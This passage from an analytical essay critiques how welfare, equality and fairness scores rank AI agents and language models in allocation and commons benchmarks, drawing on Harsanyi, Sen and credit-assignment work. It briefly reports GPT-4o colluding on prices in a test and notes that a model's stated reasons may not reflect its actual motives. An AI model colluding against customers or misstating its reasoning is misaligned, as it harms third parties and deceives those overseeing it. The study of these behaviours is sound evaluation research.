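In the 2025 results, random choice would have ranked sixth among the models. The efficiency rule scored higher than every model, although its fairness was 0.250, the value that would result if three of the 12 recipients shared all the work. Shi and colleagues had wanted the product to penalise such one-sided strategies heavily. The hybrid rule, which they intended to balance efficiency and participation, scored lower than every model.

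Multiplying fairness by return still lets one compensate for the other, since doubling the return makes up for halving fairness. The efficiency rule had 42% of DeepSeek-V3-0324's fairness but 2.27 times its return, so their products were nearly equal. The penalty for a low value becomes overwhelming only near 0, and with 12 recipients fairness can't fall below 1/12. An allocator that gave every question to the same recipient would still score higher than DeepSeek-V3-0324 if its return were above about 362.

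Whether persuasion raised a model's score depended on the same exchange rate. When the instructions threatened a penalty for inequality, Claude-Sonnet-4's fairness rose by 47% and its return fell by 26%, and its score rose by 3.11. Hunyuan-TurboS's return fell by a similar 27%, but its fairness rose by only 29%, so its score dropped by 1.77.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference for productivity over equality. This is doubtful because the efficiency rule got a return of 122.19, while no model got more than 69.46. A capable utilitarian would have come much closer to that. The models distributed work unequally without getting much of the efficiency that might have justified it. One reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that some models relied on the recipients' initial ratings instead of their actual performance.

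The return and the number of questions are different quantities, so this product also lacks the guarantee that the score never falls when one recipient becomes better off.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Multiplying the fairness and return in the table doesn't always produce the reported score. For Claude-Sonnet-4, 0.490 × 68.93 = 33.8, but the reported score is 27.98. Shi and colleagues probably calculated a score for each set of questions and then averaged the scores.

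Suppose an allocator has a fairness of 0.8 and a return of 40 on one set, and a fairness of 0.2 and a return of 100 on another. The products are 32 and 20, with an average of 26. But average fairness is 0.5 and the average return is 70, and their product is 35. In general,

average of products = product of averages + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two measures tend to be high in the same cases and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the example it is −9. If this explains Claude-Sonnet-4's score, its covariance was about −5.8, so its allocations tended to be less fair on the sets with higher returns.

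Multiplying the average figures would change the ranking. Claude-Sonnet-4 would move from fifth to first, four models would beat the efficiency rule instead of none, and random choice would rank ninth instead of sixth.

Multiplying first makes sense if each set is a separate society, because fairness in one society doesn't help those who get little in another. But sets with higher returns then have more influence on the average. Returns may be higher because the questions need shorter answers, which doesn't make fairness more important in those sets. Dividing each return by the best return available on that set would remove this effect.

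### Raising the weight on equality

Researchers who are unsure about a weight can try several. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, with a game in which an allocator divides a common pool among four players. Each player keeps some of what they receive and returns the rest to the pool with 40% added. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

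Koster and colleagues trained an allocator with virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people play, and then tested it with real people. Its objective was to maximise the surplus, the total that players keep. In a further simulation with virtual players, they added a penalty for inequality to this objective. As they gradually increased the penalty's weight, both the Gini coefficient and the surplus fell. Each point on the resulting curve is an average of 512 games.

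Such a curve is more useful than a single score because it shows how much surplus is lost with each reduction in inequality. But it applies to only one kind of allocator. Koster and colleagues also designed a simple rule that divides the pool almost equally when it is nearly full, and otherwise gives more to players who returned more. With human players, this rule produced a lower Gini coefficient than their first trained allocator, with no significant difference in surplus. The allocator in the weight experiment, which was trained later, produced a higher surplus than the rule but also more inequality.

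A low Gini coefficient can also be a sign of failure. When the allocator always offered equal shares, players had little reason to return anything, and the pool usually collapsed. The Gini coefficient was only about 0.1 because everyone's surplus was low. Putting too much weight on equality could therefore favour an allocator that causes the pool to collapse.

In games that the first trained allocator sustained for all 40 rounds, a higher surplus was associated with more equality, although the allocator had not been trained for equality. In games that ended early, a higher surplus was associated with more inequality. The relationship between surplus and equality in a single set of games therefore can't be used to estimate how much surplus is lost by increasing equality.

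Varying the weights in a sum can also miss balanced outcomes, because weighted sums tend to favour extremes. If three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two measures, no positive weights will rank the third option first, but multiplying each option's two scores will.

### Testing whether a ranking is robust

Designers of composite indices, such as those that rank countries, often test them by changing the weights, the rescaling or the way of combining measures, and by leaving out one measure at a time. If two results stay in the same order in every test, the choice of formula matters less. Heitzig and Simmons found that majority-based voting methods produced somewhat higher welfare on average, but methods that use chance did as well or better under some welfare measures and models of voters' preferences.

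Applying such a test to Shi and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the scores depend on the formula. The table below gives scores recalculated from average fairness and average return. Squaring fairness gives it more weight, and taking its square root gives it less.

| Allocator | Fairness × return | Fairness squared × return | Square root of fairness × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 37.3 | 35.8 | 38.1 |
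| Efficiency rule | 30.5 | 7.6 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 32.0 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 33.8 | 16.6 | 48.3 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 22.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-High | 18.4 | 7.6 | 28.5 |

When fairness is squared, random choice scores higher than all 20 models, and the efficiency rule scores almost the same as the lowest-ranked model. When the square root of fairness is used instead, the efficiency rule ranks first by a wide margin and Claude-Sonnet-4 overtakes the fairness rule.

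Some comparisons don't need weights. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was both fairer and more efficient than GPT-5-High, so it ranks higher on any score that rises with both measures. Grok-4 did worse on both measures than the simple fairness rule. Each of the 15 models outside the top five did worse on both measures than at least one model in the top five, and none of the top five did worse on both than any other model. On these averages, the membership of the top five is therefore robust, but the order within it depends on the weight given to fairness.

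## Whether a single score can be justified

A defender of single scores can admit all these faults and reply that researchers need one number anyway. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers have to rank agents or train them.
2. To do either, they need a complete ordering, in which any two outcomes are equally good or one is better than the other.
3. They can write any complete ordering as a number that is higher for better outcomes.
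4. Therefore they have to merge their measures into one number.

The first premise is true of a company that has to pick one model, or of an engineer whose learning algorithm needs something to maximise, but not of a researcher who only wants to know how two models differ.

The second premise is stronger than a choice requires. In the earlier choice among payoffs of (9, 1), (1, 10), (4, 8) and (3, 3), the third pair has a higher total, higher equality and a higher minimum than either of the first two, so anyone who cares about these three measures can reject both without deciding which is worse. It also gives both agents more than (3, 3). So (4, 8) is the best option even though the first two are not ranked against each other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) counts such partial orderings among the ideas that have concerned him most.

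Partial orderings leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. If (5, 6) is also available, it has higher equality and a higher minimum than (4, 8) but a lower total. A researcher can still pick one of the two, but can't claim that it is better without saying how much equality matters relative to the total.

The third premise is true if there are only finitely many outcomes, because a researcher can number them from worst to best. It can fail if payoffs vary continuously. Leximin, which compares the worst-off agents first and then the next worst off, is a complete ordering, but no numerical score can represent it. For every minimum m, leximin ranks (m, m + 2) above (m, m + 1), so a score would need a gap between the two, and the gaps for different values of m could not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but m can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than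 fractions. This hardly matters in practice. If two agents' payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, then 1,000 × lower payoff + higher payoff gives the leximin ranking.

A more practical difficulty is that an ordering doesn't determine the distances between scores. If three outcomes rank from worst to best, scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 100. An agent that reaches the middle outcome in two runs averages 2 on both scales. An agent that reaches the worst and then the best averages 2 on the first scale and 50.5 on the second. Anyone who averages scores over several runs, or trains an agent to maximise its expected reward, therefore needs to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

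Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Ranking outcomes only by total welfare, or only by the welfare of the worst-off agent, gives a single number without combining different measures. The best-known argument for a single number supports this kind of score.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi presented his aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance, for a fixed group of individuals. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

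- Each individual's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that individual, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that outcomes have numbers, called utilities, and a lottery is better for the individual if its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before chance has decided).

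It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

To see why, suppose payoffs are utilities and a fair coin decides between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each agent's expected payoff is 2, the same as from a certain (2, 2). The toss and the certain outcome are therefore equally good for each agent, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so the value of (2, 2) must be halfway between those of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, so an extra unit of utility for a given agent must always add the same amount to the overall value, however much that agent or anyone else already has. Only a weighted sum has this property, and the Pareto principle requires the weights to be positive.

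If the two agents also count equally, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all have the same value, so equality adds nothing to an outcome's value. The theorem therefore supports a single number, but not one that combines total welfare with equality.

Multiplying total welfare by equality breaks the third premise. If a coin decides between (5, 0) and (0, 5), each agent can expect 2.5, which is better for both than a certain (2, 2). The two-agent form of the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands, but 4 for (2, 2). A researcher who averages this product over many runs will therefore favour (2, 2), even though both agents would prefer the coin toss.

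### Fair chances and unequal results

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If two equally hungry agents want the same berry, giving it to the first is as good as giving it to the second. According to the axioms, tossing a coin for it is just as good, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives both agents a fair chance.

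A defender of Harsanyi can answer that getting a berry after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. This preserves the axioms, but it means that the payoffs no longer fully describe the outcome. Whether the same agent gets the berry in all 100 runs of a simulation or a random agent gets it each time, every run ends with payoffs of 1 and 0. The averages of total welfare, equality and the minimum payoff across runs are therefore the same in both cases.

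Another objection is to the third premise. Bradley, in *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*, notes the criticism that ex ante Pareto conditions make the evaluation insensitive to inequality. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives each agent an even chance of 4 or 0, as does a toss between (4, 4) and (0, 0). The third premise therefore implies that the two tosses are equally good, even though the agents always end up unequal after the first and equal after the second. Greaves accepts that somebody who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the premise. Egalitarians don't have to accept the conclusion, because one of the theorem's premises already rules out their view.

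### What the utilities measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept, at least for the sake of argument, that overall good is a sum of utilities. They deny that this amounts to utilitarianism, because the utilities come from rankings of gambles, while utilitarians want to add up well-being. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

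Adding agents' utilities can rank outcomes differently from adding their well-being. If two agents are cautious about risk, their utility might be the square root of their well-being. Well-being levels of 16 and 0 then have a higher sum than levels of 6 and 6 (16 against 12), but a lower sum of utilities (4 against 4.9). Adding these utilities gives the same formula as the Priority View, which utilitarians reject.

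Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", arguing that the early utilitarians used the word "well-being" without an exact scale. They could say that one life was better for somebody than another, but their usage didn't settle whether that difference was twice as large as some other difference. Harsanyi could therefore use rankings of gambles to fix the scale and still be talking about well-being.

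Sen described Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical importance. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) assume that a utilitarian ranking of riskless options already exists. They prove that an observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must then evaluate social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

A learning program that maximises its average payoff fits the theorem better than people do in one respect, because its designer built it to rank gambles by expected utility, with its payoff as its utility. A language model isn't guaranteed to rank gambles this way. If it consistently chooses 9 apples for certain over an even chance of 20 or none, its utility isn't the number of apples, and the theorem doesn't justify adding up apples.

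Even then, the weights remain undetermined. Harsanyi's second argument, the impartial observer theorem, is meant to show that they should be equal. Harsanyi imagines a rational person who has an equal chance of being any member of the society. This person would choose payoffs of 1 and 10, with an expected value of 5.5, over payoffs of 4 and 4. Rawls later argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance", who do not know which position they will occupy, would use maximin, which favours 4 and 4. Greaves points out that Harsanyi relies on standard decision theory and Rawls does not.

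### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

Giving agents' utilities equal weights in a sum is meaningful only if a unit of one agent's utility is comparable to a unit of another's. Doubling all of one agent's utilities changes none of its choices but doubles its influence on the sum.

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could compare utility between people, writing in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". According to Sen, economists turned away from adding utilities in the 1930s because of arguments like this. For a time they relied on little more than the Pareto criterion, which needs no comparisons between people but cannot deal with conflicts of interest. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions.

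Sen showed that adding information about who is better off than whom is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people. Different welfare rules need different comparisons, and a researcher can find out which ones a rule needs by changing the scales used to measure agents' welfare and checking whether the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

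For example, suppose two outcomes give a pair of agents payoffs of (1, 4) and (2, 2). The first outcome has a higher total but a lower minimum. Dividing the second agent's payoffs by 4 gives (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), which reverses both rankings. Adding 10 to the first agent's original payoffs instead gives (11, 4) and (12, 2). The first outcome still has the higher total, 15 to 14, but now it also has the higher minimum.

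| Rule | Comparisons between agents that it needs |
|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | None |
| Maximin | Levels (who is worse off) |
| Total welfare | Gains and losses (whether one agent gains more than another loses) |
| Total × equality | Levels, gains and losses |
| Gini coefficient | Levels, gains and losses, and a meaningful zero |

A modeller can reply that Robbins's doubt doesn't arise in simulations, because there are no hidden minds to compare. An apple adds 1 to the payoff of whichever agent eats it because the designer wrote the program that way.

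This is a good reply as long as the conclusions are about payoffs. The difficulty returns when researchers apply the results to people, as Koster and colleagues did with the allocator they had trained on virtual players. Equal amounts may be worth more to some players than to others.

A particular problem with the total is that it can be highest when the agent that benefits less from a resource also receives less of it. In the example with 16 units of food, the total was highest when the agent that got twice the payoff from any given share received 12.8 units and the other received 3.2. In a simulation, this is just an efficient division. Sen describes the same result for a person who gets less enjoyment from income because of a handicap. The utilitarian rule gives that person a smaller share, although many people would think the person had a claim to a larger one.

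Measuring happiness directly wouldn't necessarily solve this, because people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things. Rawls compared people's resources instead, and Sen compares what people are able to do with their resources. A researcher who moves from simulated agents to people has to choose among these measures, and the choice may change who counts as the worst off.

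Rough comparisons of people's gains and losses can be enough to rank some outcomes. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. If a unit of payoff might be worth anywhere from 0.5 to 2 for each person, a policy that gives one person 1 unit and takes 5 from another still lowers the total, because the gain is worth at most 2 and the loss at least 2.5. A policy that gives 3 and takes 5 could raise or lower the total, so a report should leave the outcomes with and without that policy unranked.

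### Equality against Pareto improvement

Even when payoffs are comparable by definition, a score can still go wrong by adding equality to total welfare. Take

score = total + 10 × equality,

with equality in the two-agent form. Payoffs of 2 and 6 score 8 + 10 × 0.5 = 13. Payoffs of 1.9 and 1.9 score 3.8 + 10 × 1 = 13.8. The second pair scores higher although both agents are worse off, so the score builds in the levelling down that many egalitarians want to avoid. This happens with any weight on equality above 8.4.

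The score can also fall when one agent gains and nobody loses. Payoffs of 2 and 2 score 14. If the second agent's payoff rises to 3, the score drops to 13, and it doesn't return to 14 until that agent has 8. An agent trained on this score would have a reason to prevent its partner from finding a few extra apples. When two agents have equal payoffs, a small gain for one of them lowers the score if each payoff is less than half the weight on equality, which here means less than 5. Any positive weight can cause this problem if payoffs can come arbitrarily close to 0.

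An obvious repair is to apply the Pareto criterion first and use the score only when each outcome is better for a different agent. Unfortunately, the ranking can then go in a circle:

- (2, 6) beats (1.9, 1.9) because both agents get more.
- (1.9, 1.9) beats (1.8, 8) on the score, by 13.8 to 13.47.
- (1.8, 8) beats (2, 6) on the score, by 13.47 to 13.

No number can represent such a ranking. A better option is a formula whose value never falls when one agent gains and no one loses, such as the sum of the square roots of the payoffs, or the total payoff multiplied by equality when both are calculated from the same payoffs.

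### Reporting the measures separately

Many researchers don't merge the measures. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track the state of a game with partly conflicting interests, so they reported efficiency (the total reward per step), equality, sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If an agent picks apples at steps 100, 200 and 300, its average is 200. Peace is the average number of agents per step that are not timed out by a hit from the beam.

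The four figures moved differently during training. For about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful and peace rose as agents stopped using the beam. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they depleted the supply and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined steadily. Whether the agents ended up better than they began depends on how much peace matters, and a merged score would have hidden that judgment in the weight it gave to peace.

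None of this rules out a single score. Perolat and colleagues' point is about describing what happened. Two very different situations can be equally good, so a number may rank outcomes correctly without describing them. Separate figures also need interpretation. Agents that left every apple until the last few steps would score very high on sustainability, even if they harvested very little.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applied the same approach to groups of five language-model agents in GovSim. The table gives results for some of the models it tested, averaged over the fishing game and two similar games with other shared resources, with five runs each.

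| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (%) | Gain per agent | Equality (%) | Over-usage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 20.0 | 57.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0 | 20.0 | 91.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7 | 58.5 | 91.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0 | 62.4 | 93.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 66.0 | 94.4 | 10.8 |

Any one of these columns can be misleading on its own. Claude-3 Haiku scored almost as high on equality as Claude-3 Opus, but its groups exhausted the resource in the first month. Llama-3-8B's groups also collapsed in the first month, yet they had slightly less over-usage than Claude-3 Opus's. Over-usage is the share of actions that take too much, so if one of five agents takes nearly everything, over-usage is only 20%.

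Other comparisons need no weights. GPT-4o was better than the other four models on every measure in the table. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to learn to cooperate before a greedy newcomer joined them, and every measure was worse than in the ordinary game. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8, equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%, and over-usage rose from 10.8% to 15.7%.

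### Scores that don't rank

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) show in *EconEvals* that a single number can describe a model's behaviour without grading it. They distinguish benchmarks, where a higher score is better, from "litmus tests", which measure how a model handles a trade-off that has no correct answer.

In one litmus test, a language model assigns workers to tasks for a company over 30 periods. Workers differ in productivity, and tasks differ in size. The model is told to maximise the company's revenue and to keep the workers' total pay as equal as possible, but not which goal matters more. A score near 1 means the model favoured efficiency, and a score near 0 means it favoured equality.

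A model might also get a middling score because it is bad at both goals. Fish and colleagues therefore ran additional tests in which the model had only one of the two goals and used the results to calculate a reliability score.

| Model | Litmus score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 |

All three models leaned towards equality. GPT-4o's score did not differ significantly from its score when it was told to pursue only equality (0.02). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was clearly higher than its score under that instruction (0.01), so it had struck more of a balance. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have given more weight to efficiency, or may just have been less competent. A similar check would have helped Shi and colleagues to distinguish utilitarian preferences from poor allocation.

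Another litmus test had pairs of models set prices for competing products. GPT-4o colluded more (0.71) than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.42). Collusion usually raises the sellers' joint profit, so it raises total welfare if that total covers only the agents in the simulation, even though customers pay higher prices. Fish and colleagues did not set a target for the collusion score.

### Training on one number, judging by several

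Most learning algorithms maximise a single reward, so there may be a case for merging scores for training. Researchers can still judge the result by a different standard, and training can use other information besides the reward.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents, all running the same program. The model wrote a first version, received the results and revised it three times. It was always told to maximise the average reward per agent. In one condition it was given only its previous program and the average reward. In the other it was also given Perolat and colleagues' four metrics with short definitions, as information and not as goals.

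The games were Cleanup and Gathering. In Gathering, apples regrow on a fixed schedule and agents can temporarily remove rivals by shooting them. Gallego repeated each condition three times and tested every program on five random seeds. The table shows averages, with the range for efficiency in brackets.

| Game and model | Feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 0.72 | 402.9 |
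| | Reward and metrics | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 0.84 | 452.7 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 0.97 | 502.5 |
| | Reward and metrics | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 0.97 | 502.7 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 | 233.0 |
| | Reward and metrics | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 | 294.6 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 | 386.0 |
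| | Reward and metrics | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 | 432.6 |

The metrics made little difference to efficiency in Gathering, but in Cleanup they raised it by 20% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. Gallego's explanation is that opposite mistakes can produce the same average reward. If too few agents clean the river, apples stop growing, and if too many do, cleaning takes away more reward than the extra apples add. But the first mistake lowers sustainability, while the second lowers equality because the cleaners lose reward as others eat.

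When given the metrics, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean when pollution was high, whereas with reward alone they fixed the cleaning roles in advance. In one of the reward-only programs, only four of the ten agents could ever clean. A merged score would have the same weakness as the reward, because two opposite mistakes can produce the same number.

The evidence is still thin. With three repetitions per condition, the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap considerably, and Claude's worst result in Gathering came with the extra metrics. Efficiency added no information because, with ten agents and 1,000 steps, it is just the average reward divided by 100. If the explanation is right, the benefit came from the other three metrics.

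The agents also shared one program, which removed the usual social dilemma. Their average reward is a tenth of total welfare, so the instruction to maximise it set a utilitarian goal. The experiment shows that a model can try to maximise one number while using several others as a guide, but not that this would make a selfish agent treat others better.

### Leaving the choice to the reader

The main objection to reporting the measures separately is that anyone choosing a model will still weigh them, perhaps without noticing and differently each time. Researchers also influence the choice when they decide what to measure. If a study reports only payoffs, for example, readers can't give any weight to an unequal division of labour.

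There is some truth in this. Whoever writes a training reward has to decide in advance how much of one outcome the agent should give up for another. But whoever merges the scores in a report also makes that decision for its readers, who may have good reasons to choose differently. A fishing community may care most about whether the stock survives, and an aid agency about the poorest household.

Researchers can help by stating what each choice implies. In GovSim, groups of Claude-3 Opus agents sustained the resource for an average of 6.9 months, compared with 6.6 for GPT-4-turbo, but each GPT-4-turbo agent gained 3.9 more units. On these two measures, someone who prefers Claude-3 Opus must value a month of survival at more than 13 units of gain per agent. The 95% confidence intervals for survival time extend more than two months either side of the averages, so more runs are needed before making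 this comparison.

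## Good outcomes and ethical conduct

When one agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other defects, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4. The total is 5, equality is 0.4 in the two-agent form, and the minimum is 1. All three figures describe the pair, so a score that uses only them gives the defector the same mark as the cooperator it exploited.

Other-gain distinguishes the cooperator, at 4, from the defector, at 1, but it also depends on what the partner does. An agent that always cooperates with another cooperator has an other-gain of 3 per round. An agent that cooperates only half the time with a constant defector also averages 3, because the defector gets 4 in half the rounds and 2 in the rest. The less generous agent scores just as high because its partner always defects, which raises the partner's own payoff.

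The problem is worse in a larger society. Since the total is the same for every member, ranking the members by other-gain just reverses their ranking by own payoff. The poorest agent ranks first, whether it gave its food away, lost it to a thief or, like the agent that failed to learn in Jaques and colleagues' orchard, never picked any apples.

### Comparing an act with its alternative

To judge an agent's conduct separately from its partner's, an observer can ask what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting always raises the other agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the cooperator's by 1. By this measure, an agent that always cooperates adds 2 per round to its partner's payoff, and one that cooperates half the time adds an average of 1, whatever their partners do. The partner's behaviour still matters in the Volunteer's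 Dilemma, where calling the electricity company helps a neighbour more if that neighbour wouldn't have called.

The observer also has to decide how long to follow the effects. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent's other moves stay fixed. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, but it also makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which lowers the partner's payoff by 1 and raises the agent's by 2. The act is a sacrifice over one round, but after two rounds both agents have gained 1.

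Engineers make the same kind of comparison when they train teams. If all agents share one reward, each gets the same number whether its own act helped, did nothing or got in the way. In 1999 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward:

difference reward = group result − group result with a standard act in place of the agent's own.

An agent's choice affects only the first term of its difference reward, the group result, so whatever raises the reward raises the group result by the same amount. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each of which decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, aiming for the devices' errors to cancel out. Agents that learned from the shared result did worse than a simple search, while agents with a difference reward based on their average action did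 better.

### Which alternative?

Each agent's act is compared with a standard act, the baseline. Suppose the group result is total payoff and a cooperator faces a defector. If the baseline is defection, the cooperator scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the defector scores 0. If the baseline is cooperation, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 5 − 6 = −1. The cooperator is ahead by 1 in both cases, but the baseline determines whether defecting counts as doing harm or only as failing to help.

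Using inaction as the baseline excuses an agent that walks past a drowning neighbour, because walking past is inaction. The baseline can also be too strict: if an agent takes 4 apples that its neighbours would have eaten from a shared tree, its other-gain is −4 compared with taking nothing, even if everyone else takes 6.

Compared with average conduct, the same agent has an other-gain of +2. This standard seems fairer, but it depends on how the other agents behave. If the average agent commits ten thefts, an agent that commits eight gets a positive score.

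The average can also be taken over the agent's own current habits. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes this version, called aristocrat utility, which compares the result of each act with what those habits would produce on average. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time and its partner defects. The expected total is 4.9, so cooperating scores 0.1 and defecting scores −0.9. These scores are useful in training because the agent can learn from them which acts to repeat. But the agent's average score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and every other agent also averages 0, however often it cooperates, so a researcher can't use the average to compare agents' conduct.

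The agent's absence is a more drastic baseline than inaction. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls one such measure "wonderful life utility", because it roughly compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed". In Li and colleagues' simulated city, an agent that stays in a block of 26 residents has no effect on anyone when the baseline is inaction. If the agent were absent, however, each of its 25 neighbours would get 1 instead of 0.98, so measured against absence it lowers their total by 0.5, which few people would call a wrong.

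### When several agents are each enough

Suppose two agents poison the same well, and either dose alone would make the village lose 10 units. Removing one agent's dose would not reduce the loss, so each agent has a difference reward of 0, although together they caused the whole loss.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could have acted. If two agents each put in enough poison to cause a loss of 10, whoever acts first causes the whole loss and the other adds nothing, so each agent's share is 5. With 100 such agents, the share drops to 0.1, even though each did exactly what a lone poisoner would have done. It is hard to see why the presence of others should make the act a hundred times less serious.

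Helpful acts raise the same problem. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates eight agents fighting a fire on a 64 × 64 grid. The program replays each step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting, and that agent's credit is the amount of extra burning. An agent that treats the same cells in the same way as a teammate gets no credit. This discourages wasted effort, but as a measure of conduct it gives no credit to a volunteer who comes to help and finds someone else already doing the job.

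Difference rewards worked well for training. The burn score, which measures how long cells burned on average, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs.

Many simulations can't be replayed like this, so researchers train a neural network to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that a common version of this method assumes the agent has tried every action often enough in each situation. Moghaddasi checked four such networks against replays. They explained about 90% of the variation in the team's results, but their estimates of the credit due to individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. A model that accurately predicts how well a society will do may therefore give poor estimates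 of what each member contributed.

### Intention, knowledge and luck

Even an exact comparison with the alternative measures only an action's effects. Suppose two agents each give 5 units of food to a starving neighbour. One wants the neighbour to live, and the other wants to keep it alive until it brings in a harvest that the agent can steal. If the simulation ends before the harvest, the two gifts have identical effects, but most people would call only one of them kind. To investigate motives, a researcher can look at the reward formula used to train a learning agent or read a language model's stated reasons. Neither method establishes the motive, because agents don't always learn what the formula rewards, and a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice.

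Judging conduct by outcomes is also difficult because an outcome doesn't reveal what the agent knew. Suppose an agent tells a hungry neighbour where it last saw food, but the food has since moved. The neighbour wastes a day, just as it would have if the agent had lied. An observer could instead judge the act by its expected effects given what the agent knew. But an agent that never checked its information would then escape blame for every mistake, so the observer also has to consider how easily the agent could have checked.

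Two agents with the same knowledge and goals can produce different outcomes through luck. Suppose each lights a cooking fire next to a dry wood, with a 1% chance of starting a blaze that would cause their neighbours a loss of 1,000 units. Only one of the fires spreads. Judging by results assigns a loss of 1,000 to one agent and none to the other, while judging by expected effects assigns a loss of 10 to each. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and they disagree about whether the unlucky agent is more blameworthy.

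An agent that learns from lucky results will repeat bad decisions, so researchers who train agents have a practical reason to remove luck. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) write in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that measuring an action's influence is partly about "separating skill from luck". Averaging over many runs removes the effect of chance events, but not of luck in the opportunities an agent gets. An agent that has never met a weaker neighbour, for example, has had no chance to rob one.

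A consequentialist, who holds that only outcomes ultimately matter, can reasonably reply to all three cases that intentions matter because they predict what an agent will do next. The agent that is waiting for the harvest will steal it if the simulation runs longer, the careless one will mislead more neighbours, and the one that lights fires near dry woods will eventually burn one down. On this view, the cases show only that the observer stopped too early. If two agents would behave identically in every situation they could face, the difference in their motives would affect nobody.

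This reply is easier to apply in simulations than in life, because a researcher can extend the run, change the partners or remove the witnesses. But a researcher who tests an agent in many situations to find out what it tends to do is measuring a disposition, and has to give up judging the agent by the payoffs of a single game. The reply also won't satisfy people who think that giving a gift while planning a theft is already a betrayal, even if the giver dies before the harvest and never steals anything.

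### Theft and donation

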